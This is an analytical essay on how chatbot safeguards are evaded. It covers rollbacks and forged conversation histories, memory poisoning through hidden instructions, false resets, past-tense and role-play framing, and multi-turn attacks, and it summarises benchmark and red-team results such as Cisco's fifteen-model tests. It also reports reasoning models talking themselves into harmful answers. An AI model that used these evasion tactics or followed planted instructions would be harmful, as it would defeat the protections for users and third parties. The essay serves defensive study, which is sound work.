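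Anthropic's investigators learned far more from these outside signals than Claude could have learned from the request. Even so, Jacob Klein of Anthropic told The New York Times that the company did not know whether anyone intended to turn the research into a weapon (*Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*). Gain-of-function research, which gives a virus new or stronger abilities, can also contribute to vaccines. Anthropic had to decide based on the institution and the risk.

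Verified access also does little for honest people without institutional backing, such as a student learning to find security flaws. In a log, that student might look much like the inexperienced bounty hunters Talos could not classify. The model still has to judge these users' requests from the conversation alone.

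## Conversation resets: retries, altered histories and new chats

A model that has to judge a request from the conversation alone needs the complete conversation, but users can easily remove parts of it. Chatbot apps let people ask for a different reply, edit an earlier message, delete old messages or open a new chat. Xing, Li and colleagues (2026), whose *VCT* is a design for verifiable chat records, point out that these features make it unclear what the "true" history of a conversation is. Most people presumably use them for innocent reasons, such as fixing a typo or replacing a dull answer.

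The resets differ in what the model no longer reads:

| Reset | What the model loses | What it still reads |
|---|---|---|
| Retry | Its last reply | The request and everything before it |
| Rollback | The refused request, the refusal and anything later | The messages before the refused request |
| Altered history | Whatever the user's software leaves out or rewrites | A history that may include invented messages |
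| New chat | The whole conversation | The system message and any stored memory |
| False reset | Nothing | The whole conversation, plus a claim that it no longer counts |

### Retries

A retry relies on the randomness in the model's replies. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four small models from Meta, Alibaba and Google, 20 times each with varying randomness. Another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled each reply as a refusal, a partial answer or a full answer. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests drew replies with different labels.

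That figure also counts changes from a refusal to a cautious partial answer, and the judge was not always consistent, so it doesn't mean that a quarter of refusals turn into harmful answers on a retry. Even with randomness set to zero, 5% to 12% of requests changed label over five attempts, and Larsen traced some of those changes to the judge alone.

The instability was also concentrated in certain subjects. Of 112 requests for copyrighted text, 89% were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 replies had the same label, while none of the 15 requests about self-harm were unstable. Retrying therefore seems to help a user most when the model's replies to the same request already vary. The tests used single requests to models much smaller than the leading commercial ones, so the percentages may not apply to long conversations with current products.

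A retry leaves the same request in the conversation, so the model has as much evidence of the user's aim as it had the first time. The retry only gives the user another of the repeated chances described earlier.

### Why a removed refusal matters

A rollback removes some of that evidence. Suppose a user asks the library's chatbot for a borrower's name and it refuses. He then goes back and replaces the message with a question about what sort of person borrows the book. The new question looks like idle curiosity because the history no longer contains the refused request, which could have helped the chatbot recognise a second attempt.

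The refused request shows what the user wanted, and the refusal shows that the model had already detected the problem. The rollback removes both from the model's context, but the user still knows which wording failed. An attacker can therefore try one approach after another while the model processes each as if it were the first. Withdrawn messages should therefore count towards the search budget, as they did in the automated Crescendo tests.

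A refusal is imperfect evidence of bad intent, because models also refuse harmless requests. A nurse who asks about a dangerous dose, gets a refusal and rewords her question can produce the same sequence of messages as someone planning a poisoning. A service that treated every rollback after a refusal as hostile would punish people whose harmless requests had been refused. The content of the refused request is a better guide to intent than the refusal itself.

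Although the model can't read a deleted exchange, the provider could keep a record of it. In the system that Xing and colleagues propose, editing a message or requesting a new reply opens a new branch of the conversation and keeps the old one. Each question and answer has a hash, a short code calculated from its text. Changing a single character changes the hash. When a user deletes a conversation, the system replaces it with a deletion marker and keeps proof that the earlier version existed. In a prototype, the extra security data took up 0.9% of the storage for 21 KB of text.

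The researchers designed this for courts and auditors, who need to know whether a chat transcript is genuine. A safety filter could use the same branches to detect that a user had tried six versions of a refused request. But nobody can reconstruct a message from its hash, so the provider would have to keep the text of the abandoned branches, which the user thought he had removed.

### When the user's software supplies the history

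Like Anthropic's service for programmers, many other services rely on the client (the software on the user's side) to send the conversation history with each message. According to Microsoft's *Jailbreaking is (mostly) simpler than you think* (2025), many of these others accept the history with very little checking, so someone who controls the client can insert replies that the model never wrote.

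Microsoft tested forged conversation histories on 20 models in March 2025, with up to five attempts per task, and checked the results by hand. Two versions of Llama 2, the oldest models in the test, resisted every time. Each of the other 18 produced forbidden content for at least six of the ten tasks in the published results. Newer models have since replaced most of these models. Microsoft did not report how the models handled the same tasks with a genuine history, so the results don't show how much the forgery contributed.

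The weakness is in the service around the model. GPT-4o failed nine of the ten tasks, yet Microsoft states that ChatGPT, which offered the same model at the time, is not vulnerable to this attack because it keeps the conversation on its own servers, as Microsoft's Copilot also does. Testing a model's safety through one service may therefore provide little information about its safety in another.

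Small websites are often less careful. Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Meets the Web*, examined 17 chatbot plugins, ready-made chatbots that businesses add to their sites. Eight of the plugins, installed on about 8,000 websites, sent the history from the visitor's browser without any check that it was genuine. (Some of those chatbots were probably out of order, since only 125 of 200 randomly chosen sites in the wider study had one that worked.)

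Seven of the eight plugins also accepted forged system messages. These give a visitor's words the developer's authority, which undermines the ranking of instructions by source. A visitor could also forge a login record, which would defeat the staff login suggested for the library. In controlled experiments, forging the history made it three to eight times easier to get a chatbot to do things its owner had not intended, such as write computer code. Such misuse costs a shop money but rarely endangers anyone, so the ratio is weak evidence about dangerous requests.

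After Kaya and colleagues reported the flaw, the makers of the most widely used plugin fixed it. That plugin accounted for about half of the affected sites. The second most popular vulnerable plugin still allowed forged histories but began logging a warning when it detected one.

### Keeping or signing the history

The simplest remedy is for the provider to keep the history on its own server and accept only the new message from the client. Changes a user makes to the history on his own computer then never reach the model. However, the provider has to store the conversations, and Microsoft says that having the client send the history is popular because it is easier to run for large numbers of users.

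A provider that prefers not to store conversations can sign them. It uses a secret key to calculate a code from the whole history and sends the code to the client with the reply. The client returns the history and the code with the next message, and the provider recalculates the code. If someone has changed, added or removed a word, the codes will not match, and an attacker can't produce a matching code without the key.

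Signing a conversation does not by itself prevent a rollback, because a copy from before the refusal still has a valid signature. To detect the substitution, the provider must at least record which version is the latest. This does not help if the app lets users edit earlier messages, because a rollback is then a permitted use of the product.

Strict checking also causes problems for honest programmers, who sometimes write a model's earlier replies themselves, for example to show it the style they want. With open models, which users can download and run on their own machines, users can leave out the check. Microsoft therefore considers the problem hard to solve for these models unless their designers build signatures into how the models take in text.

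Hash checks detect altered histories very well where a provider can enforce them. In *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers*, Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and Mukharom (2026) compared a hash of each stored history with the hash from the previous turn. For each model they tested, the check caught all 126 altered histories and raised no false alarms, as expected, since any change to the text changes the hash.

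The researchers add that "integrity is not truth". If a user falsely claims in message 3 to be the head librarian, and the software stores the message faithfully, the history will pass every check. Signing stops forged replies by protecting the record of what people and the model wrote, but it doesn't stop users from making false claims of authority.

### A reset that never happened

In a false reset, a user tells the model that a new conversation has begun, or that the earlier one no longer counts, while the old text remains in the context. An attacker would want the model to drop its earlier caution but keep the material he planted. A hash check can't detect this because the history hasn't changed.

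Giovanny and colleagues argue, informally as they acknowledge, that no filter outside the model can catch every manipulative instruction in the current message without also stopping legitimate ones. In their tests, older defences that look for suspicious patterns flagged 35% to 50% of harmless sessions. With better filters, the models accepted a planted falsehood 0.0% of the time when the instruction had a recognisable form, but 47.7% to 49.5% of the time when it was reworded, about the same as without the filters.

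A false claim that the chat has been reset should be easier to deal with than a false claim of permission, because the service can check whether the chat history is empty. It is harder to work out what the user means, since people often write "let's start again" when they only want to change the subject.

A chatbot can follow a change of subject and still take the earlier messages into account. Under the *Model Spec*, a later instruction overrides an earlier one of equal rank, so a user can withdraw a request for short answers. But this rule doesn't cancel the developer's rules or change the fact that the user asked for a borrower's name ten minutes ago.

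### Safety summaries: taking a warning into the next chat

A real new chat removes all the earlier context, including anything the user planted, so a Crescendo attack would have to start over. But someone who splits a task into innocent-looking parts, as some of the attackers in the Talos logs did, loses very little.

People who are in danger, or are dangerous to others, also open new chats without intending to deceive the model. Suppose a user writes that he wants to frighten a former partner, then starts a new chat the next day and asks how to find out where someone lives. Plenty of people ask that for ordinary reasons, and without the first conversation the model can't tell that this case is different.

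OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) announces safety summaries, which preserve some of this information in short factual notes about earlier conversations that ChatGPT can use in later ones. A model trained for safety reasoning, which OpenAI does not name, writes the notes. ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern, and may then try to calm the situation, withhold details or suggest something safer.

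OpenAI keeps the notes for "a limited time" but does not say how many days. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised it on when to create a note, how much of the earlier conversation might be relevant and how long the model should consider it. In May 2026 the work covered only suicide, self-harm and harm to others, so the hackers and fraudsters in the Talos logs were outside its scope. OpenAI may explore similar methods for biology and cybersecurity.

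OpenAI internally tested the updates on GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model at the time, using invented high-risk cases spanning several conversations. It reported that safe responses improved by 52% in cases of harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm, but did not publish the rates before or after the change.

OpenAI also didn't say whether the improvements were relative or in percentage points. A relative improvement of 52% would raise a safe-response rate of 20% to about 30%, or a rate of 60% to about 91%. An increase of 52 percentage points would raise the 20% rate to 72%.

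A rate can't exceed 100%, so before the updates the model must have failed to give a safe response in at least 34% of the harm-to-others cases and 28% of the suicide and self-harm cases. Those minimums assume the improvements were relative. If they were in percentage points, the earlier failure rates were even higher. OpenAI had chosen difficult cases, so these are not failure rates for ordinary use. GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.878 on OpenAI's standard self-harm test, which is too high to improve by 39%.

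The results don't isolate the effect of the notes, since OpenAI had also changed the model's training. It did not say who judged the replies or how many conversations it used. The tests imitated people in high-risk situations, but someone who knows about the notes might keep any sign of intent out of their chats or open a second account. The improvements therefore don't show a reduction in the attack success rate.

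### How accurate the notes need to be

OpenAI also assessed the notes in more than 4,000 evaluations, where they averaged 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy score is more worrying, because an inaccurate note could affect how ChatGPT treats someone in a later conversation.

An average of 4.34 could mean that many notes had small errors or that a few were badly wrong. If the scale ran from 1 to 5, for instance, about one note in six could have received the lowest score and the rest a perfect one. That is an extreme case, but ruling it out would require the distribution of scores.

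It would also help to know how often ChatGPT creates a note about someone who poses no danger. Suppose one user in 10,000 is at serious risk, and the system detects 90% of them but wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the other users. Among a million users, it would write notes about 90 people at risk and about 1,000 who were not. The real figures may be much better or worse, but OpenAI has not published them, and they can't be inferred from high scores for the average note.

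In tests of everyday chats, OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between responses with and without the summaries. This is reassuring for most people, whose chats rarely give ChatGPT a reason to use a summary, but the test was less suited to finding problems for the few people with a mistaken one.

### What the notes cost in privacy

A warning that users could switch off would be of little use against someone who wanted to avoid it. OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* explains that turning off memory and personalisation does not turn off these safety features. Even in a temporary chat, ChatGPT may use information from earlier conversations for safety. Temporary chats do not appear in the user's chat history, but OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days.

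Users can review, correct and delete much of what ChatGPT remembers for personalisation. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* treats safety uses as separate from those controls, and it describes no way for users to read or correct a safety summary. This is a serious drawback if some summaries are wrong. But if users could delete them, an attacker would do so before opening the next chat. OpenAI could let users see and dispute a summary but not delete it, although a human reviewer might then have to read the conversation to settle the dispute.

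OpenAI already allows a limited number of employees and contractors to read users' content for purposes such as investigating abuse. Cnews.cz's *Vaši konverzaci s ChatGPT čtou stovky externích lidí*, which cites the news site 404 Media, reported that outside workers who rated ChatGPT's answers also saw a summary of the user's memory. Those summaries serve a different purpose from the safety notes, but the case shows that information stored about a user may reach people the user didn't expect. Someone who is thinking about suicide may be less willing to talk if the conversation leaves a lasting record.

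OpenAI has since introduced Private Safety Processing, which aims to detect misuse without exposing customers' data, according to The American Bazaar's *OpenAI unveils new safety system to prevent misuse of customer data* (2026). Limiting how long the notes last is another protection, but a patient attacker can wait for them to expire.

### How memory carries a claim past a reset

A chatbot's ordinary memory feature can help an attacker. OpenAI explains that ChatGPT stores saved memories separately from chats, and that deleting a chat does not automatically delete a memory that came from it. Suppose a user claims to be a security tester, and ChatGPT saves this as a memory but refuses his next request. Deleting the chat removes the refusal but not the saved claim. The fraud operator in the Talos logs gained the same advantage by writing a false job and blanket permission into a coding assistant's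 memory.

Someone other than the user can also plant a memory. Microsoft (2026) describes a hypothetical case, based on reports from security researchers, in which a shared document contains hidden instructions. The assistant reads the document and does nothing unusual at first. Days later, in an unrelated conversation, the instructions cause it to store the attacker's content, and the attacker starts receiving updates to the user's schedule. By then, the user has little reason to suspect the document.

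Microsoft says that if a system has no memory, an attacker has to succeed in a single prompt. Crescendo shows that an attacker can also work gradually over several prompts in one chat, but memory does let them spread this approach over several chats.

In Microsoft 365 Copilot, classifiers remove suspected malicious instructions before the assistant saves a memory. Another check compares an explicit change to memory with what the user wanted, and a log records updates so that investigators can trace them. Microsoft also recommends recording where each memory came from and reassessing the memory before the assistant reuses it.

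Recording the source is probably the most useful of these measures against a planted claim of authority. A filter is unlikely to remove a statement about the user's job, because it contains no malicious instruction and remembering such details is one of the main purposes of memory. If the memory states only that the user is a penetration tester, the model may treat this as settled. Adding that the user said so in a chat and nobody checked gives the model the same reason for doubt that it had when he first made the claim.

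Safety summaries need the same care. When a user describes a violent plan and then claims that it belongs to a novel, the summarising model has to record both the plan and the claim. If the summary states as fact that the plan belongs to a novel, it carries the user's excuse into the next chat along with the warning.

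## Hypothetical framing: asking what a model would say if asked

A user who says that a violent plan belongs to a novel has put it in a hypothetical frame. The frame may make a character appear to be the speaker instead of the user, or set the events decades in the past. Readers can still use any working instructions the text contains.

Most hypotheticals are harmless because they can be answered without dangerous details. A crime novelist writing about a woman who poisons her husband needs to know how the character hides her nerves at breakfast and what the doctor suspects, but rarely needs the dose. A historian can explain why a terrorist group turned to chemical weapons without describing how to make them. Students debating whether torture could ever be right to stop a bombing don't need to know how the bomb is wired, and safety researchers can report how often a model gives dangerous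 instructions without printing any.

One way to check an answer is to ignore the hypothetical frame and look at the information the answer contains. If the library's chatbot writes a story in which a librarian names a borrower, the story is harmless if the name is invented but not if it is the borrower's real name. The two versions might be otherwise identical, so recognising that a text is fiction isn't enough to tell whether it is safe.

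The check works less well when the harm depends on someone believing the words. A false news report in a novel about propaganda doesn't deceive the novel's readers, but a user can copy it out and post it as real news.

### "What would you do if asked?"

A user who asks a chatbot what it would say if asked something may want a description of its behavior or a sample reply. If a user asks a library's chatbot what it would do if someone wanted a borrower's name, it can reply that it would decline because loans are private. That describes a policy without revealing any loan. But the user may want to see the imagined reply itself, and the model has to write the answer to produce a realistic sample.

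A detailed description can still help an attacker. If a chatbot accurately lists which requests it would refuse and which it would accept, the attacker could avoid some failed attempts.

In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) asked four models to predict whether they would refuse each of 300 requests, then sent the same requests in new conversations. The requests ranged from harmless to clearly harmful, and each had three wordings. The predictions were correct 95.7% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 93.0% for Claude Sonnet 4, 88.9% for GPT-5.2 and 80.0% for Llama 3.1 405B.

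Many of these cases were easy, but a model's accuracy fell to between 56% and 79% when it refused some wordings of a request and answered others. Someone who always guessed the more common response to three wordings would be right about 67% of the time. GPT-5.2 did about as well, Llama did no better, and the two Claude models did somewhat better.

Claude Sonnet 4's mistakes mostly made it look safer than it was. It predicted a refusal but then answered in 60 cases, and predicted an answer but then refused in only three. GPT-5.2's mistakes were more evenly split between the two kinds, and it gave 80% of its wrong predictions the highest confidence rating. A model's prediction that it will refuse is therefore weak evidence about borderline requests, which are the ones a tester most needs to know about. Gondil didn't test whether a prediction made earlier in a conversation changes the model's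 later answer.

Two other experiments support the same conclusion. In *Looking Inward* (2024), models without special training refused about half of the hypothetical questions about their own behaviour, sometimes replying that a language model can't predict what it would have said. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) describes models as "poor witnesses to their own refusals". Its researchers got far fewer usable questions by asking Claude Opus 5 to write ones it would refuse than by generating questions from examples and screening them by the same rule.

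### Moving a request into the past

Changing a request's tense is one of the simplest frames. At the library, someone could ask who had a book last spring instead of who has it now, and either answer would identify a borrower. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) took 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test collection, and had GPT-3.5 Turbo reword them as questions about the past. They allowed 20 attempts per request and counted a request as successful if GPT-4 judged at least one reply harmful. They then repeated the experiment with questions about the future.

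| Model | Direct request | Past tense, 20 attempts | Future tense, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 61% |
| o1-mini | 3% | 84% | 45% |
| o1-preview | 2% | 78% | 56% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 25% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 5% |
| Llama-3 8B | 0% | 27% | 11% |

The 88% for GPT-4o reflects both the past-tense wording and repeated attempts. A single past-tense attempt raised the rate from 1% to 57%, so the rewording accounts for most of the increase. Twelve requests failed on all 20 attempts.

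The past tense worked best for subjects such as hacking and fraud, where general knowledge is often enough. It was less effective for harassment, disinformation and sexual content, perhaps because those requests contain words that make them easy to recognize. It also sometimes failed on very specific tasks, such as writing a poem in praise of a particular event, probably because a question about how people did something in the past calls for a description rather than a new poem.

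The measured success rate also depended on which model judged the replies. With Llama-3 70B as the judge, the past-tense success rate in the same experiment was 65% for GPT-4o and only 25% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) later tested the study's judging method on 330 replies to various attacks, none of which contained an obvious refusal. The published percentages imply that the method labelled 138 replies as successes and that human reviewers agreed with 55 of those labels. This error rate doesn't apply directly to the 2024 results, because the reviewers required a complete answer to the original question and the method ran on GPT-4o mini instead of GPT-4. Still, the 2024 successes probably include some replies that would have been little use to an attacker.

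Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested past-tense requests on o1-mini and o1-preview, models that write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. They noted that many of the replies that counted as successes were generic. The summaries of the reasoning often acknowledged that the request might be harmful, but the model answered anyway because the question was about history. A separate filter on users' messages blocked 78% of the direct requests but only 27% of those reworded in the past tense.

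The researchers offer two explanations for why models refuse past-tense requests less often than future-tense ones. Refusal training may have included more harmful requests about future or imagined events, or the models may treat historical questions as more innocent. Both could be true, and comparing the tenses can't distinguish between them.

Retraining can fix the weakness, but it also makes the model refuse more harmless requests. The researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo further on a mix of ordinary conversations and 394 past-tense versions of half the requests, each paired with a refusal, then tested it on the other half. When the refusals made up 2% of the training data, the attack success rate fell from 74% to 24%, and the model refused 6% of harmless requests on similar topics, up from 3%. At 5%, the attack never succeeded, but the model refused 22% of the harmless requests. At 30%,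 it refused 61% of them.

A company can therefore train a model to resist a known frame. These examples covered only the past tense, though, and an attacker can use many other frames.

### What newer models do

The models in that study are now old. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) cautions that the models tested in the original papers on older attacks may have been more susceptible than newer ones. Huang and colleagues reran 11 attacks on Llama and GPT models and found that success rates generally fell with newer releases.

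The difference between tenses has lasted longer. Said and Sani (2025), in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, put 60 harmful requests to GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, in English and in Hausa, a West African language. They sent each version of a request once. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled 84.4% of replies unsafe when the request was in the past tense, 60.0% in the present and 42.8% in the future.

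The present-tense figure is far higher than the 0% to 3% for direct requests in the table above. The requests may explain some of the difference, since they included questions about cheating in exams and tampering with utility meters, which models may be more willing to answer than questions about bombs. The judge may also have been stricter. The 84.4% therefore does not show that models have barely improved since 2024. The comparison between tenses is more informative because the underlying requests were the same. Future-tense wording made these models safer than direct requests did, whereas in 2024 it had made models less safe.

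Image generators show a similar gap. In *PAST2HARM* (2026), at the largest search budget, past-tense requests succeeded 41% of the time against GPT-Image-2 and 57% against Gemini Nano Banana Pro. Future-tense requests succeeded 20% and 30% of the time, respectively.

Some newer models resist other kinds of rewording well. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tested a persuasive rewording sent in one message, without feedback from earlier failures. The rewording succeeded in 3.00% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.8, 0.42% against Fable 5 and 7.63% against Fable 5.1. An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five judges agreed that the reply was harmful. These low rates don't show that the past-tense weakness has gone, because the study counted attempts rather than requests and tested persuasion rather than a change of tense. The higher rate for Fable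 5.1 suggests that a later version is not always more resistant.

In *ADVERSA* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both gave a harmful answer in the first round when the attacker presented a request as graduate-level research. *ADVERSA* included only five conversations per model, so the result shows that an academic frame can still work but not how often.

### Invented scenes and roles over several turns

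An attacker can also build a frame gradually, so that the imagined situation fills much of the conversation history before the harmful request arrives. *SafeDialBench* (Cao, Jing and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, includes two such tactics. In scene construct, the user invents a protective or beneficial situation that hides the purpose of the request. In role play, the model takes on a character and may give an unsafe answer to stay consistent with it.

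The benchmark has 4,053 conversations in English and Chinese, each with three to ten turns. People wrote the user's messages, adapting them to replies from GPT-4, Doubao or ChatGLM. The researchers then gave 19 models the same test, using these finished conversations as the history. The success rates could be too low because the user's messages could not adapt to the model being tested. They could also be too high because a model that would have refused at message 2 still received message 3 as if the conversation had gone smoothly.

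For the main results, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored each reply from 1 to 10 on whether the model recognised the risk, handled it safely and kept to its position. Each conversation took the score of its lowest-scoring turn, and anything below 7 counted as a successful attack. The models' average scores in the six subject areas were all between about 6.6 and 8.4, so a slightly different threshold could have changed many results. Longer conversations also had more chances to produce one low score.

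Most models had attack success rates between 52% and 70% by this measure, according to Cao's conference slides (2026), also titled *SafeDialBench*. Human experts who reviewed 100 of the conversations agreed with the automated judgments just over 80% of the time.

For four models, Cao and colleagues also published success rates for each tactic:

| Tactic | What the user does | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
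|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose reverse | Asks for the reverse of something acceptable | 78% | 72% | 69% | 81% |
| Topic change | Moves from harmless subjects to a harmful one | 46% | 46% | 48% | 64% |
| Fallacy attack | Argues from false premises | 54% | 39% | 57% | 41% |
| Role play | Gives the model a character | 40% | 40% | 46% | 51% |
| Scene construct | Invents a well-meaning situation | 27% | 25% | 46% | 51% |
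| Probing question | Raises the sensitivity step by step | 38% | 30% | 44% | 35% |
| Reference attack | Describes something neutrally, then refers back to it | 29% | 22% | 46% | 35% |

Role play and invented scenes were far from the most effective tactics. Crescendo, which the researchers ran on the same models for comparison, succeeded 50% to 56% of the time and did better than both on nearly every model. (Cisco's tests of fifteen commercial models give more recent results for role play.)

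The ranking is less certain than the table suggests. Cao and colleagues describe topic change as minimally effective elsewhere in the paper, although it has the second-highest average in the table. The categories also overlap. In their published example of scene construct, the user asks for the opposite of sensible marriage advice, which sounds more like purpose reverse.

Another of their examples involves DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons before answering. After a conversation about preventing child abuse, the user asked what abusive parents do to their children. The model's reasoning described the subject as sensitive, then concluded that the user might want to recognise abuse, and the model answered in detail. The researchers treat this as a failure, much like the o1 models justifying an answer on the grounds that the question was historical. But a worried teacher might ask the same question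 in order to recognise abuse. Whether the answer was harmful depends on what its details would let someone do, and the question's framing is a poor guide to that.

### Judging the answer instead of the question

OpenAI has tried to build this distinction into training. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's o3 model two versions of a question about igniting a material used in fireworks, both asking for the same information. The model fully answered the version that read like a technical exercise and refused the blunter one. It had learned to decide whether to answer based on the user's apparent intent, which is easy to disguise.

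Safe-completion training instead rewards the model according to the reply it produces:

r = h × s

Here h is how helpful the reply is and s is how well it complies with the safety policy, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A full set of dangerous instructions might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 and 1, for a reward of 0.1, while a general explanation without the dangerous details might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. The reward therefore favors giving as much help as the policy allows, or suggesting a safer alternative when the model can't help directly.

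OpenAI also changed the policy's test from whether the user was seeking advice on wrongdoing to "meaningful facilitation", meaning whether the reply would make a harmful act materially easier. A broad overview of how car thieves work is acceptable, but a detailed procedure is not. If applied consistently, this rule makes most framing pointless, because a bomb recipe is equally useful in a history lesson and in a direct answer. The rule also lets a crime novelist get help with a harmless scene, such as one set at breakfast.

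To test safe-completion training, Yuan and colleagues took about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users and had a language model judge four replies to each. GPT-5 Thinking, which had this training, was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on ambiguous requests and 10 on malicious ones. The two models differed in many other ways, so the researchers also trained a matched pair that differed only in their safety training. The safe-completion version was safer on ambiguous requests and about as safe on the rest.

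The remaining failures were also less serious. In a separate test on biology, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe replies carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. On 2,000 prompts about illegal behaviour, human reviewers rated 90% of GPT-5 Thinking's replies safe, compared with 85% of o3's.

These are good results for ordinary use, but the prompts came from a sample of ChatGPT's users, not from an attacker who keeps changing the frame until one works. The models that scored the replies during training were also given the prompt, so a convincing frame might have influenced them. If a user openly says he wants to hurt someone, the policy requires the model to refuse general information that it would normally give. An attacker therefore still gains something by hiding his purpose, although the policy should limit him to a general overview.

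Said and Sani's results for GPT-5.1, a successor to GPT-5, are harder to reconcile with the theory. In English, the share of unsafe replies rose from 38% for direct requests to 83% for requests in the past tense. If GPT-5.1 had safety training similar to GPT-5's, people using past-tense requests may still have been able to obtain details that the policy forbids. The judge may also have labelled as unsafe the kind of overview that OpenAI permits. Distinguishing these explanations would require comparing what the replies enabled someone to do, as well as the rates.

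*ALTSTEER* (2026) proposes a more cautious approach that keeps the boundary between answering and refusing but makes refusals more helpful. That would make a permitted overview less likely to be too detailed, but it would bring back the problem of deciding which requests to refuse.

Under either approach, a user could still combine several permitted overviews into a harmful answer, unless whoever judges the latest reply also considers what it adds to the earlier ones.

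## Cisco's tests of fifteen commercial models

Cisco's 2026 tests of fifteen commercial models included that tactic of splitting a request into acceptable parts and combining the answers. In *Proprietary Problems*, a report dated 27 May, Conley and Chang (2026) measured how often each model failed when an attacker had only one message and when the attacker could read each reply before writing the next. Most of the models did worse in the longer tests, but Amazon's three did much better, which makes the comparison harder to interpret than most press accounts suggested.

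### How Cisco ran the tests

Cisco sent the same 2,006 single prompts to each of the fifteen models, 30,090 in total. Many used a known trick of wording, such as impersonation or paraphrase, and Cisco's researchers deliberately included prompts with high success rates. For the multi-turn tests, Cisco ran 6,986 attacks in 1,456 conversations, or about 466 attacks per model. It tested the models without the system messages and content filters that a finished chatbot might have.

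There were nearly five times as many attacks as conversations, and Conley and Chang don't explain exactly what separates one attack from the next. They analysed five strategies and usually made five attacks per model in each category of harm, so they may have tried each strategy once on each goal. In that case, an attacker who tried all five strategies on a model against which 11% of attacks succeeded could have achieved anywhere from 11% of the goals, if every strategy succeeded on the same ones, to about 55%, if no two strategies succeeded on the same goal.

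Conley and Chang do not identify the judge either. They used yes-or-no labels that Cisco's testing process had already given the attacks, and they treat the mix of human and automated review as outside the report's scope. They also give no maximum number of turns or retries. Because these limits and the choice of judge can both change a success rate considerably, the figures are most useful for comparing models that went through the same test.

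### What the rates can and cannot rank

Ten of the fifteen models had these attack success rates:

| Model | Developer | Single prompts | Multi-turn attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | xAI | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | xAI | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Nova Micro | Amazon | 64.9% | 30.9% |
| Nova Lite | Amazon | 63.6% | 28.9% |
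| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 4.7% | 23.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 3.6% | 16.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| Nova 2 Lite | Amazon | 34.1% | 7.9% |

The single-prompt rate for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*. The other five models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, and the Mini and Nano versions of GPT-5.4. Their multi-turn rates were between 12.2% and 13.5%.

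With 466 attacks per model, a rate near 13% has a margin of error of about three percentage points either way, which is too wide to rank those five models. Even Nova 2 Lite's lead over Claude Opus 4.5 could be due to chance. The true margins are probably wider, because the calculation assumes the attacks were independent, and several may have shared a goal. The differences at the top of the table are far too large for these margins to matter.

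Conley and Chang conclude that single-prompt results do not reliably predict multi-turn results. This holds for how often attacks succeed, since single prompts worked on GPT-5.4 only 2.7% of the time but a quarter of the longer attacks did. Their evidence that the ranking of models also changes comes largely from Amazon's three models. The rank correlation between the two tests, where 1 means identical orderings and 0 means unrelated ones, is 0.47 for the ten models in the table. Without Amazon's three it is 0.86, and both tests rank the two Grok configurations and Gemini 3 Pro as the most vulnerable.

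### Why Amazon's models did better in the longer tests

Conley and Chang report the Nova results without explaining them. It would be a mistake to conclude that a long conversation makes these models safer. An attacker with several messages can always begin with the best single prompt and stop if it works. If Cisco's multi-turn attackers had opened with the same 2,006 prompts, and a success at any point had counted, their success rate against Nova Lite could hardly have fallen below 64%. They must have used different openings, pursued different goals, or both. (A stricter judge for the longer attacks could also lower the rate, but Conley and Chang do not mention one.)

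Suppose a library chatbot's only serious weakness is that it reveals a borrower's name to anyone who claims to be another library's chatbot. If 60 of 100 single prompts make that claim, the chatbot fails at least 60% of the single-prompt test. If the multi-turn attackers mostly ask innocent questions and work towards the name gradually, they may succeed only 8% of the time. The chatbot would then look safer in conversation, even though a visitor who made that claim would get the name at message 1 or message 10.

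Impersonation was the most successful type of single prompt in Cisco's test, at 37.5% across all fifteen models. The published rates imply that more than half of all the successful single prompts came from tests of Amazon's three Nova models, so Cisco's list of the most dangerous single prompts largely reflects what works on Nova.

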